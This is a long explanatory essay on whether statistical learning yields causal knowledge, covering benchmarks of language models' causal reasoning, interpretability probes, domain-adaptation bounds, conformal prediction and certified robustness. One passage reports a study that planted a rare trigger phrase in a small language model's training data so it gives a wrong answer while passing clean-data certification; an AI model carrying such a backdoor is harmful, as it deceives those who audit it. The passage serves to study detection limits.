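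Even when a test includes harmful shifts, its average score may hide them. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% for four-fifths of patients and lowers it from 80% to 60% for the rest. Overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 84%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples where models that were better on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half the test set. Such a search could find some groups by chance, but many of the examples it found had something recognisable in common. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity, and on those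 with conditions of the lining around the lungs.

The objection explains why ordinary training wins so many comparisons, but it doesn't establish that causal methods would win better ones. A test can show that a model relies on colour without showing that IRM is the right remedy. Accepting only tests where spurious cues reverse also risks circularity, because those conditions favour causal predictors. That choice is reasonable for a safety test, which should include rare dangers, but the results are little evidence of how often such shifts occur.

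Nastl and Hardt's tasks came from real differences between places and groups of people. They think advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets where those methods succeed. They mention promising results on wild animal photographs in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024). Salaudeen and his colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

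### Matching the method to the shift

Salaudeen and Koyejo divide the causal graphs that researchers have studied by whether ordinary training across several domains already finds features that carry over to new ones. Test results suggest a similar division by the kind of shift.

| What changes | What tends to work best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of people, while the odds for each kind of person stay about the same | Every useful input | Probably many of Nastl and Hardt's tasks |
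| A non-causal cue becomes somewhat less reliable | Every useful input | The cue that falls from 90% to 75% |
| A non-causal cue reverses or disappears | Causal inputs, or training that discourages use of the cue | Colour in ColoredMNIST, chest tubes |
| The mechanism that produces the outcome | New data from the new setting | The effect of class size on learning |

The problem in the last row affects both causal and ordinary predictors. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had a much weaker effect in California. Class size affects outcomes in both states, but a predictor that applied the Tennessee effect to California would overestimate the benefit. They add that social scientists generally expect causal effects to vary like this.

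The case in the third row is the main reason to use causal knowledge, and it usually requires someone to suspect a particular cue. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests that correction is easiest when the cue is simple and changes a lot between environments, as colour does, and harder when the changes are subtle and spread over many features. A hospital that suspects its model relies on chest tubes can measure the model's accuracy on patients with collapsed lungs who had no tube when X-rayed. This requires no causal graph or new training method, but someone has to record which patients had tubes.

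## Can statistical training produce causal reasoning?

Correcting a shortcut such as the chest tube usually requires someone to suspect it. People would need to supply less of this knowledge if AI systems could work out cause and effect themselves. Language models are obvious candidates because much of their training text reports experiments, but they might only be able to repeat the published results.

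### Learning to experiment by imitation

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent could learn to experiment and use the results just by reading about past experiments, as long as it can run its own experiments afterwards. Suppose the training data show an expert who always starts by intervening on each variable in an unfamiliar system, then uses the results to reach a goal. The interventions follow the same routine every time, so an imitator can repeat them on a system it has never seen. In principle, it can also learn from the same data how to use the results, because by then it has all the information relevant to the decision.

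They tested this on systems of five variables, A to E, with a new random causal graph each time. The agent could intervene for five steps, and then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. It was trained only to copy an expert's recorded actions. In the training data D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test D was the best variable to change to raise E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value.

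The agent had therefore found and used a causal link that was absent from its training data. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training data recorded an expert's interventions and the agent made new ones during the test. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the agent had to make these new interventions and could not just watch the variables.

They also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. They gave it groups of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and a hidden rule rewarded picking the object that was unique in one of these properties. The model could change an object to make it unique in, say, shape, and then pick it to see whether a reward followed. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the rule only ever concerned two of the three properties. The model applied the strategy to the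 third property only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

These were small systems with no feedback loops, and the expert always chose good experiments. Most text is much messier. Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents that also practise actively will usually learn more robust strategies. Their results do show that a system trained on passive data isn't necessarily limited to the causal links in that data.

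### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models recite causal facts without being causal themselves. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Passive data don't determine the effects of interventions unless somebody adds causal assumptions.
2. Text can contain those assumptions, or even the answers. People measured temperatures at different altitudes and worked out that altitude affects temperature. Then they wrote this in encyclopaedias.
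3. A model can therefore answer a causal question correctly because the words of the question and the words of the answer go together in its training text. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this is the only way language models get such questions right.
4. So the models are parrots, and they will also repeat causal claims that are false.

The first two steps are correct, and Zečević and colleagues call the second a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem.

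The argument depends on its third step, for which there is little evidence. Zečević and colleagues say that proving it would require identifying what generated the causal facts in the training text, showing that those facts are the answers that best fit the training objective, and showing that the models give those answers. They consider the first two tasks infeasible or extremely difficult. Their experiments address only whether models give those answers, but a model that worked out the answers would often give the same ones.

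The agent that discovered D's effect on E is not a language model, so its success doesn't refute the conjecture. It does refute the more general idea that a passive learner can only repeat causal links from its data. The agent copied its strategy for discovering causes, as science students do. A defender of the idea could still call that parroting, but the strategy is far more useful than a copied list of causes.

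Zečević and colleagues also suggest that learning a fact from physical measurements amounts to understanding it, while learning the same fact from an article does not. Most people know that smoking causes cancer only from reading or hearing it, and they can still use that knowledge to decide whether to smoke. Whether to rely on a system depends more on whether its answers stay correct in cases its training text didn't cover than on how it learned them.

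Zečević and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on 20 questions like "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", including versions with longer chains and shuffled letters. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got them all right. On a related set of 15 questions, some about invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", GPT-4 also got everything right once the prompt included worked examples. Zečević and colleagues point out that the chain questions were online before GPT-4's training, and that a model given worked examples may copy the pattern of reasoning. Both worries are reasonable, and researchers have since designed tests to avoid them.

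### Ruling out recall

The best-known early successes may have relied on memorised training data. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of named variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time, well ahead of algorithms that infer the answer from measurements of the variables. But they also found that GPT-4 had memorised part of the dataset the pairs came from.

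Zhijing Jin and colleagues removed this help in a test called Corr2Cause, published the same year. Each problem lists which of several lettered variables are correlated or independent, then asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, they can't both be effects of C. GPT-4 scored about 29 out of 100 on a measure where random guessing scores about 20. Models with extra training on such problems did much better, but the improvement did not hold when the researchers changed the wording or the letters.

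In CLadder, a test from 2023, a language model is given a causal graph and some probabilities, all described in words, and must answer a yes-or-no question about association, intervention or a counterfactual. Some questions describe situations that contradict common sense, and others use meaningless words. GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions correctly, or 70% when the prompt led it through the steps of a formal derivation.

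These scores come from models that are several generations old. In 2025, Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar reported that models trained to reason at length before answering did considerably better on Corr2Cause than earlier ones.

Newer tests often invent the whole system, so a model can't have read about it beforehand. *Think Fast* (2026) describes one in which a substance called Dextranol becomes active when another, Rexvultane, is toxic, unless something blocks the effect. The model has to name the one change that would make Dextranol active, which can mean working backwards through a long chain of rules. But the prompt states every rule, so the test measures deduction from a known causal model, not the ability to discover one.

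*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) went further by adding data. A program draws a random causal model, generates a table of records from it and has a language model write a story that describes the causal graph. The system under test reads the story, analyses the records with code and answers a question. Sometimes the graph and the records don't determine the answer, as with the hidden-coin data, and the system should decline to give one. On questions with a single correct response, including those it should decline, GPT-6 Astra was right 96% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were each right about 81% of the time. Changing only the stories and variable names made little difference to the results, which is hard to explain if the systems were recalling particular facts.

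Each run included only about 34 such questions. The story also supplied the graph, so a model could succeed by applying identification rules learned from textbooks. Even so, earlier models often failed at this kind of deduction, and a purely statistical training objective evidently doesn't prevent models from learning it.

### Finding causes in an unfamiliar system

A harder test is to find the causes by experiment. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, simulated production systems such as greenhouses and data centres whose output had dropped. An agent had 15 experiments, and in each it could either measure the system as it ran or set any of about 25 controls and see what happened. The scenarios were realistic, but the program assigned each control's causal role at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses did not help the agent find the cause.

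An agent passed if its repair achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its account of the causes was mostly right. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The other nine models did worse, and several never passed. The table shows how often Astra found a working repair, whether or not it explained the causes correctly. Each figure covers 18 attempts.

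| What makes the system hard to repair | Working repair |
|---|---|
| The cause is hidden and only one setting reaches it | 83% |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78% |
| The treatment works only within a range of doses | 72% |
| In the records, the helpful change looks harmful | 56% |
| Two independent causes each account for part of the loss | 6% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% |

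Astra could often recognize a misleading correlation, which critics of statistical learning say such systems can't do. It tested a relevant control on its own in 94% of its first-run attempts. It usually failed later, by missing the right dose or a second control.

A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tested them in that order found a working repair in 51% of the systems, compared with Astra's 53%. It confirmed the repairs by experiment and needed no sophisticated reasoning about causes, so a good repair rate is weak evidence of such reasoning. The agents' explanations are more informative, and across all the models only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct account of the causes. An operator could still have good reason to use a repair without a correct account, because an experiment had shown that it worked.

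Chen and colleagues also found that an agent's performance depends on how much of its earlier work it can see. Normally each agent saw only its latest result and its own notes. When the researchers gave Astra the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. Limited memory, rather than poor causal inference, therefore caused some of the failures.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests adaptation in a different way. The player gets no instructions and must work out what each move does and how to win by playing. People can solve every game, and a system's score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with people. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored under 1%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness,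 the software that connects a model to the games. Using the standard harness makes this score comparable with other models' scores. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, so the result depended heavily on the harness, as it did in ACED.

A player can learn what a move does in an unexplained game only by trying it, so a high score is good evidence that a system can learn the effects of its own interventions in a new environment. It is much weaker evidence that the system can cope with confounding, because players don't have to draw conclusions from misleading records of what other people chose. The games also let a player explore before it has to win. Richens and Everitt's theorems concern agents that decide well immediately after a change, without practice, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system meets their conditions.

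### Looking inside a network

Behavioural tests can't distinguish a system with a correct model of its environment from one whose shortcuts happened to work. Some researchers have therefore looked for models of the environment inside the networks.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million randomly generated sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They didn't tell it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about one in 10,000. The researchers then trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

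A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activity so that the probe would indicate a different disc on one square. The network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that no real game could produce. This intervention is much stronger evidence than the probe alone that the network uses the information.

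But a network can predict well without an accurate world model. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and reached the destination. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over other streets. One network completed nearly all of its trips under normal conditions, but only about two-thirds when there was a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn.

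Networks trained on random routes did better than those trained on efficient ones. Similarly, a network trained on random Othello games recovered the structure of the game much better than one trained on championship games. Vafa and colleagues suggest that random data include a wider variety of situations. For example, if a taxi driver always takes the best route, the data don't include what happens after a wrong turn.

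Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025, when they trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were extremely accurate. They then trained it a little more to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity, but it did badly. They searched for a formula that summarised its predicted forces, and found one that looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Continuing the curve is enough to forecast an orbit, but predicting what would happen if the sun became twice as heavy requires knowing about the force.

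### Does the network implement a given causal model?

Causal abstraction, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, tests a hypothesis about how a network reaches its answers. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two and then adds the third. We run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6. We then copy the activity that we think represents 4 + 5 = 9 from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. The more such swaps produce the predicted answer, the better the evidence that the network implements the proposed causal model.

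In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it whether a price lay between two limits. Its behaviour under swaps closely matched that of a causal model with two yes-or-no variables: whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper limit.

To make a swap, researchers need a mapping that says which pattern of activity stands for which variable, and they usually look for a simple one. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights couldn't do the task at all, but a flexible enough mapping still gave a perfect match, because the mapping itself did the computation.

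This makes the test trivial only if the mapping is unrestricted. With a simple mapping, a network could easily fail, so passing is informative. But the conclusion then depends on an assumption about how networks store information, which the swaps can't establish. That assumption plays much the same role as a causal graph in the proofs about transporting a trial's results.

### Training a network on causal effects

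Developers can also train a network to estimate causal effects directly. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes the method. A program draws a random causal model, generates records from it without intervening, and calculates the true effect of an intervention. The network has to predict that effect from the records alone. After training on a huge number of such cases, it can estimate an effect from a new table of records in a single pass, with a measure of its uncertainty and no further training.

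This is still statistical learning, in which each training example is a whole dataset and the label is a causal effect. The causal knowledge comes from the developers' choice of which causal models to simulate. The paper on CausalPFN, one such network, proves that the network's estimate of an effect approaches the true value as the number of records grows if and only if the effect is identifiable within the range of causal models used in training.

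The two-coin example shows why. Suppose half the training cases came from the direct model, where P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8, and half came from the hidden-coin model, where it is 0.5. Both models produce the same records, so the network's best single estimate is the average, 0.65, which is wrong under both models no matter how many records it receives. If the training cases left out the hidden-coin model, the network would confidently output 0.8 even when a hidden coin produced the records. CausalPFN's training similarly used only causal models in which the recorded variables account for all the confounding.

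Stith and colleagues compared three of these networks with traditional methods on simulated outcomes for people in real job-training records. CausalPFN's estimates of the average effect were off by 17% on one version of the data and 24% on the other. A well-tuned traditional method was off by 28% on the first version and 4% on the second, and took half an hour, compared with CausalPFN's 18 seconds. The other two networks were off by about 90% on both versions because they consistently estimated effects close to zero. Training on causal effects therefore doesn't ensure good estimates, even when the effect is identifiable, as it was here.

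### Does better prediction give better causal estimates?

A network trained only to predict can also help estimate a treatment's effect. Statisticians often start by predicting how likely each person was to receive the treatment, and what outcome to expect with and without it. They then combine these predictions into an estimate of the average effect. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, tested whether TabPFN, a network that predicts very well from tables, improves the estimate. Their study has not yet gone through peer review.

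In simulations, TabPFN's predictive skill carried over to causal estimates. With complicated confounding and 5,000 records, its estimates were biased by less than 2%, compared with 8–10% for combinations of several conventional methods and about 30% for simple regression. It also did best on average in simulations based on real pregnancy records, with a bias of 0.8% compared with 1.6% for the next best method.

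The exception was in the pregnancy simulations, where TabPFN sometimes made predictions for the same people whose records it had been given as examples. It had effectively memorised who was treated, so it separated treated from untreated people almost perfectly, even though treatment was only weakly predictable. This made the causal estimates worse, because if a model predicts with certainty that each treated person would be treated, it implies that no untreated person is comparable. With one common way of combining the predictions, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 58% of the time. Weckstein and colleagues fixed this by making the predictions for each person from other people's records.

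In every simulation, the recorded variables were guaranteed to be sufficient to identify the effect. In real records they may not be, and the usual checks may not reveal the problem. One standard check is whether treated and untreated people look alike on the recorded variables after the analyst weights them by their chance of treatment. In the complicated simulation, simple regression did well on this check but still gave badly biased estimates, because the variables that drove treatment and outcome were not the ones in the table. Weckstein and colleagues could see the error only because they had set the true effect.

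## What can be guaranteed without a causal model?

Proofs about the effects of interventions rest on causal assumptions that data can't fully confirm. But researchers have proved guarantees for systems that learn only correlations. These guarantees limit how often a system makes mistakes, or show that a small disturbance can't change its answer, and some hold even when conditions change in ways nobody predicted.

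### Guarantees for unchanged conditions

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a classic example:

$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{4}{m}\left(d\ln\frac{2em}{d}+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here $\hat R(h)$ is the error rate of a rule *h* on *m* training examples, and *R(h)* is its error rate in the population they came from. The VC dimension *d* measures how flexible a family of rules is by the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every rule in the family at once.

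For straight lines that divide points on a plane, *d* is 3. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the square root is about 0.12, so a line that misclassifies 5% of the training points will misclassify at most about 17% of new ones. If *d* were 5,000, the square root would be above 2, and the bound would be useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Such bounds are usually useless for large neural networks too.

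Held-out test records give much tighter bounds, because the model is fixed before the test begins. One rule set in the pneumonia project, learned only from correlations, labelled 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of them died. If the researchers fixed the rule set before looking at the test records, a standard calculation guarantees with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of such patients would die.

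Both calculations assume that new cases come independently from the same population as the old ones. Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most guarantees for statistical learning assume an unchanged environment. The 1.5% would therefore no longer be a guaranteed limit once doctors started sending these patients home.

### Why new settings need assumptions

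In 2007 Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for a model that moves from an old setting to a new one:

$$R_{\text{new}}(h)\le R_{\text{old}}(h)+D+\Delta$$

The probability of a group of inputs can differ between the two settings, and *D* is twice the largest such difference for any group. Δ measures how much the right answers to the same inputs differ between the settings. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time in a hospital where 60% of patients are young, and moves to one where 55% are young. If nothing else differs, *D* is 0.1, Δ is zero, and the model will be wrong at most 15% of the time. If only 10% of the new patients are young, *D* is 1 and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

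A developer can use unlabelled records, which describe the new patients but not their outcomes, to estimate how much the inputs differ. But as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* notes, estimating how much the right answers differ usually requires some labelled data from the new setting.

A better learning method can't avoid this problem. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make learning across settings possible:

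- The inputs in the two settings are similar.
- Some rule in the family under consideration does well in both settings.
- The probability of each answer, given the input, is the same in both settings. This is called covariate shift.

Covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions are provably not enough. Any method that sees no labelled examples from the new setting will, in some cases, do no better than guessing, however much data it has.

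For example, suppose all the patients in the training records are under 40 and all recovered. The new patients are all over 60, and either all will recover or none will. Covariate shift holds because no age appears in both groups, and in either case a simple age cut-off predicts every outcome correctly. But the available data are the same in both cases, so any method must make the same predictions in both, and in one of them at least half of those predictions will be wrong.

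A common remedy is to reweight the training examples to resemble the new inputs. Ben David and colleagues showed that reweighting can greatly improve learning in one task and ruin it in another, even when the two tasks' data are indistinguishable. Another remedy is to train a network to remove information about which setting an input came from. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that making the inputs look alike can't create labels where the old setting offers no information about them.

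Stronger assumptions make learning possible but may require a lot of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new setting, which are often easy to collect.

These results apply to causal methods too. A transport formula works because its diagram supplies assumptions that link the settings. The alternative to such assumptions is to observe outcomes in the new setting.

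### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a common version. For a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, it might work like this:

1. Fit the model to some of the records, and keep 99 other patients for calibration.
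2. Predict the stay of each of these 99 patients, and measure how far off each prediction is.
3. Sort the 99 errors and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 3 days.
4. For a new patient, give the range within 3 days of the prediction. If the model predicts 5 days, the range is 2 to 8 days.

The proof assumes that the 99 patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the range contains the true stay.

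This holds for any model, including a neural network that nobody understands. A poor model gives wide ranges. But the 90% is an average over patients, so the results can be much worse for some groups.

The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change after calibration. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) trained a model on January's messages from Telegram channels that report on war, to predict which messages people would forward most. Its prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They contained it 93% of the time in January but only 82% of the time by May.

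### Known changes in the inputs

If we know how the inputs will change, we can correct for it. Suppose the model's error is at most 2 days for every young patient and for 60% of old ones. In the original hospital, 75% of patients are young, so a margin of 2 days covers 90% of patients. In a new hospital, 25% are young, so the same margin covers only 70%.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved that weighting the calibration patients restores the guarantee. Each patient's weight is the frequency of such patients in the new setting divided by their frequency in the old one, so here a young patient has a weight of 1/3 and an old patient has a weight of 3. The margin must be wide enough to cover patients who carry 90% of the total weight, which means all the young and about 87% of the old. If a margin of 4 days covers them, the new hospital should use 4 days.

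The method requires covariate shift, meaning that patients with the same recorded inputs must have the same distribution of stays in both hospitals. It also requires the weights to be known or very accurately estimated, which is hard when each input has thousands of numbers, as an image does. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a method for such inputs.

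If we can't describe the change but can put an upper limit on its size, we can use a margin wide enough to cover every change up to that limit. Maxime Cauchois and colleagues developed methods that do this. If the actual change is small or harmless, the margin will be wider than necessary.

### Adjusting after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès took a different approach, called adaptive conformal inference, which needs no assumption about how conditions change. It makes predictions one at a time, sees the true outcome after each, and adjusts:

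$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, and αₜ is the error rate the method uses to set the width of its range at step *t*. The value of errₜ is 1 if the range missed the true outcome and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how fast the method adjusts.

With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each success raises αₜ by 0.001, which narrows it. The adjustments cancel out when there are nine successes for every miss.

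Gibbs and Candès proved that after *T* steps

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

If α₁ is 0.1 and there are 10,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0.91/100, or 0.0091, so the method must miss between 909 and 1,091 times. This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses to make the method fail. After only 100 steps, though, the right-hand side is 0.91, so the bound is almost worthless.

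The proof first shows that αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below zero, the method gives a range that includes every possible answer, so it can't miss and αₜ rises. If αₜ exceeds one, the method gives an empty range, so it must miss and αₜ falls. Each miss lowers αₜ by a fixed amount, and each success raises it by a fixed amount. Because αₜ stays within these bounds, the number of misses can't drift far from its target.

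Gibbs and Candès tested the method by using it to predict the volatility of individual stocks from daily prices. With a fixed α, coverage for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90%. They also replayed the 2020 American presidential election, feeding in county results from east to west. Coverage with a fixed α dropped whenever the results reached a new time zone, but the adaptive version stayed near 90%.

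### What the long-run bound leaves out

The method needs each true outcome before it makes the next prediction. Gibbs and Candès list outcomes that arrive late or in large batches as open problems. A model that predicts five-year survival would get its first correction after five years.

Averaging over time can also hide long runs of errors. With the settings above, αₜ climbs from 0.1 to about 1 after 900 successes in a row, and the ranges become very narrow. The method could then miss more than 100 times in a row before αₜ fell below zero, and still satisfy the bound. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one, and lists several later attempts to improve on it. One of these, Gibbs and Candès's follow-up *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjusts the step size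 as the data arrive.

The bound also averages over cases, as ordinary conformal prediction does, and useless answers can meet the target. A weather forecaster could say "any temperature at all" on nine days out of ten and give an empty range on the tenth. She would be right exactly 90% of the time without using any weather data. So a good coverage figure means little unless the ranges are also narrow enough to use. The bound does not limit their width, which depends on the quality of the underlying model.

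How well the method does over shorter periods also depends on its design. When Gibbs and Candès measured the stock errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility, coverage swung much further from 90%, though the long-run bound still applied.

### Competing with the best forecaster

Adaptive conformal inference is closely related to online learning, in which a system makes a decision, sees how it turned out and adjusts before the next one. Many online learning methods have low regret, which here means that they do almost as well as the best single option from a fixed list, judged in hindsight. In their theorems, Richens and Everitt measure regret against a stricter standard, the best possible policy.

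Suppose a system can follow any of ten forecasters each day. It gives them equal weight at first, and after each day it reduces the weight of each forecaster according to the size of the error. Each day it picks a forecaster at random in proportion to the weights. If each day's loss is between 0 and 1, the system's expected total loss over *T* days with *N* forecasters exceeds the best forecaster's by at most

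$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

when the system chooses the rate of reduction well. For ten forecasters and 10,000 days, this is about 107, or about 0.011 a day. The result holds for any sequence of weather.

If all ten forecasters are bad, the system may do no better than the least bad one. The comparison also assumes that events would have been the same whichever forecaster the system followed. This holds for weather, which doesn't react to forecasts, but not for a hospital, where following a different adviser would have changed what happened to the patients. Low regret of this kind therefore doesn't show that the system's decisions were nearly as good as those the best adviser would have made.

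### Small changes to an input

Randomised smoothing guarantees that small changes to an input can't change the answer. Even a very accurate image classifier can give a different answer after an opponent makes changes too small for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

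Let *p_A* be the probability of the most common answer under this noise, and *p_B* that of the runner-up. They proved that no change to the image smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. Here σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the standard bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

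If σ is 0.5, *p_A* is 0.9 and *p_B* is 0.1, then *R* is about 0.64. An opponent could change one value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each, without altering the answer. The answer stays the same because a slightly changed image produces mostly the same noisy copies as the original. In the worst case, a change of size 0.64 would reduce the share of copies that get the winning answer from 90% to 50%, so any smaller change leaves that answer in the majority.

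Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier. The guarantee holds regardless of how the network works, so it doesn't require analyzing the network, as formal verification does. But the probabilities have to be estimated. In their main tests they used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large.

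In their best result on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 image categories, 49% of answers were both correct and certified against any change up to 0.5. The same classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images. For changes up to 3, only 12% of a noisier version's answers were both correct and certified.

These radii are far smaller than the shifts that cause trouble in hospitals. If removing a chest tube from an X-ray changed 1,000 pixel values by 100 levels each, the size of the change would be about 12. A classifier could have a certificate for every image in a test set and still rely on the tube.

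### Do certified predictions certify the reasons?

Shakhovska and colleagues argue that even perfect guarantees about predictions can't establish that a model is trustworthy. Their proof compares two models that differ only in how they treat an input that is always zero in the certification data, such as a sensor that is inactive in normal operation. One model gives this input a large weight, and the other ignores it. They make the same predictions on all the certification data, so they get the same accuracy and conformal coverage. If the sensor switches on after deployment, their predictions diverge. In a simulation, the model that ignored the input was right 82% of the time after the input became active, and the other was right 41% of the time.

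They found the same pattern in a small language model after planting a rare phrase in its training data to trigger a wrong answer. Coverage on clean data stayed at 88% to 90%, the same as without the planted phrase, but the phrase's success rate in triggering the wrong answer rose from 39% to 99%.

The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist but, as Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge, not that they are common. They conclude that detecting the problem requires access to the model's internal structure. That is true if the certifier has only the certification data, but a person who can choose the model's inputs could switch the sensor on and watch what happens. Knowing which inputs to try is difficult, because there are far more possible trigger phrases than sensors.

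They use "explanation" to mean a profile of how strongly the model's output depends on each input. They measure its fidelity by comparing it with a reference profile, so the certifier must already have a trustworthy one. Someone also has to recognise which dependencies are dangerous, as with the asthma rule.

### The effect of a new action

Suppose a hospital uses adaptive conformal inference, with a target error rate of 1%, to decide which pneumonia patients to send home. The method labels each patient "will survive" or "uncertain", and an error is counted whenever a patient labeled "will survive" dies. The model has learned the asthma pattern, so the hospital starts sending asthmatics home, and some die. Each death lowers αₜ, and the method labels more patients "uncertain" until the error rate returns to 1%. The guarantee holds throughout, but the hospital learns only from the deaths that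 its new policy is dangerous.

Lihua Lei and Candès have extended conformal prediction to outcomes under treatments a patient didn't receive. The people who got a treatment and those who didn't are different mixes of patients, so they reweight one group to match the other. In a randomised trial, the experimenters know each person's chance of treatment, so the weights are exact and the coverage guarantee holds without a model of how the treatment works. With ordinary hospital records, the guarantee also requires the conditions for a back-door adjustment, which the pneumonia records did not meet.

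## What do symbolic reasoning and formal proof add?

Ideally, a hospital would have a proof that its discharge policy is safe before it sent anybody home. Engineers can prove that some systems will never do certain things, but they first have to write down, in exact symbols, what the system does and what condition it must meet. The proof covers only that condition. For example, an engineer could prove that a program applies the pneumonia project's rules exactly as written, including the asthma rule, but that wouldn't show that the rules are safe.

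### What a machine-checked proof establishes

In a formal proof, every step follows by a fixed rule from earlier steps or from stated axioms. Programs called proof assistants check such proofs. In Lean, one of the most widely used, a small core program called the kernel checks each step the same way whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. People can examine a program of that size closely, even if the proofs it checks are far too long to read.

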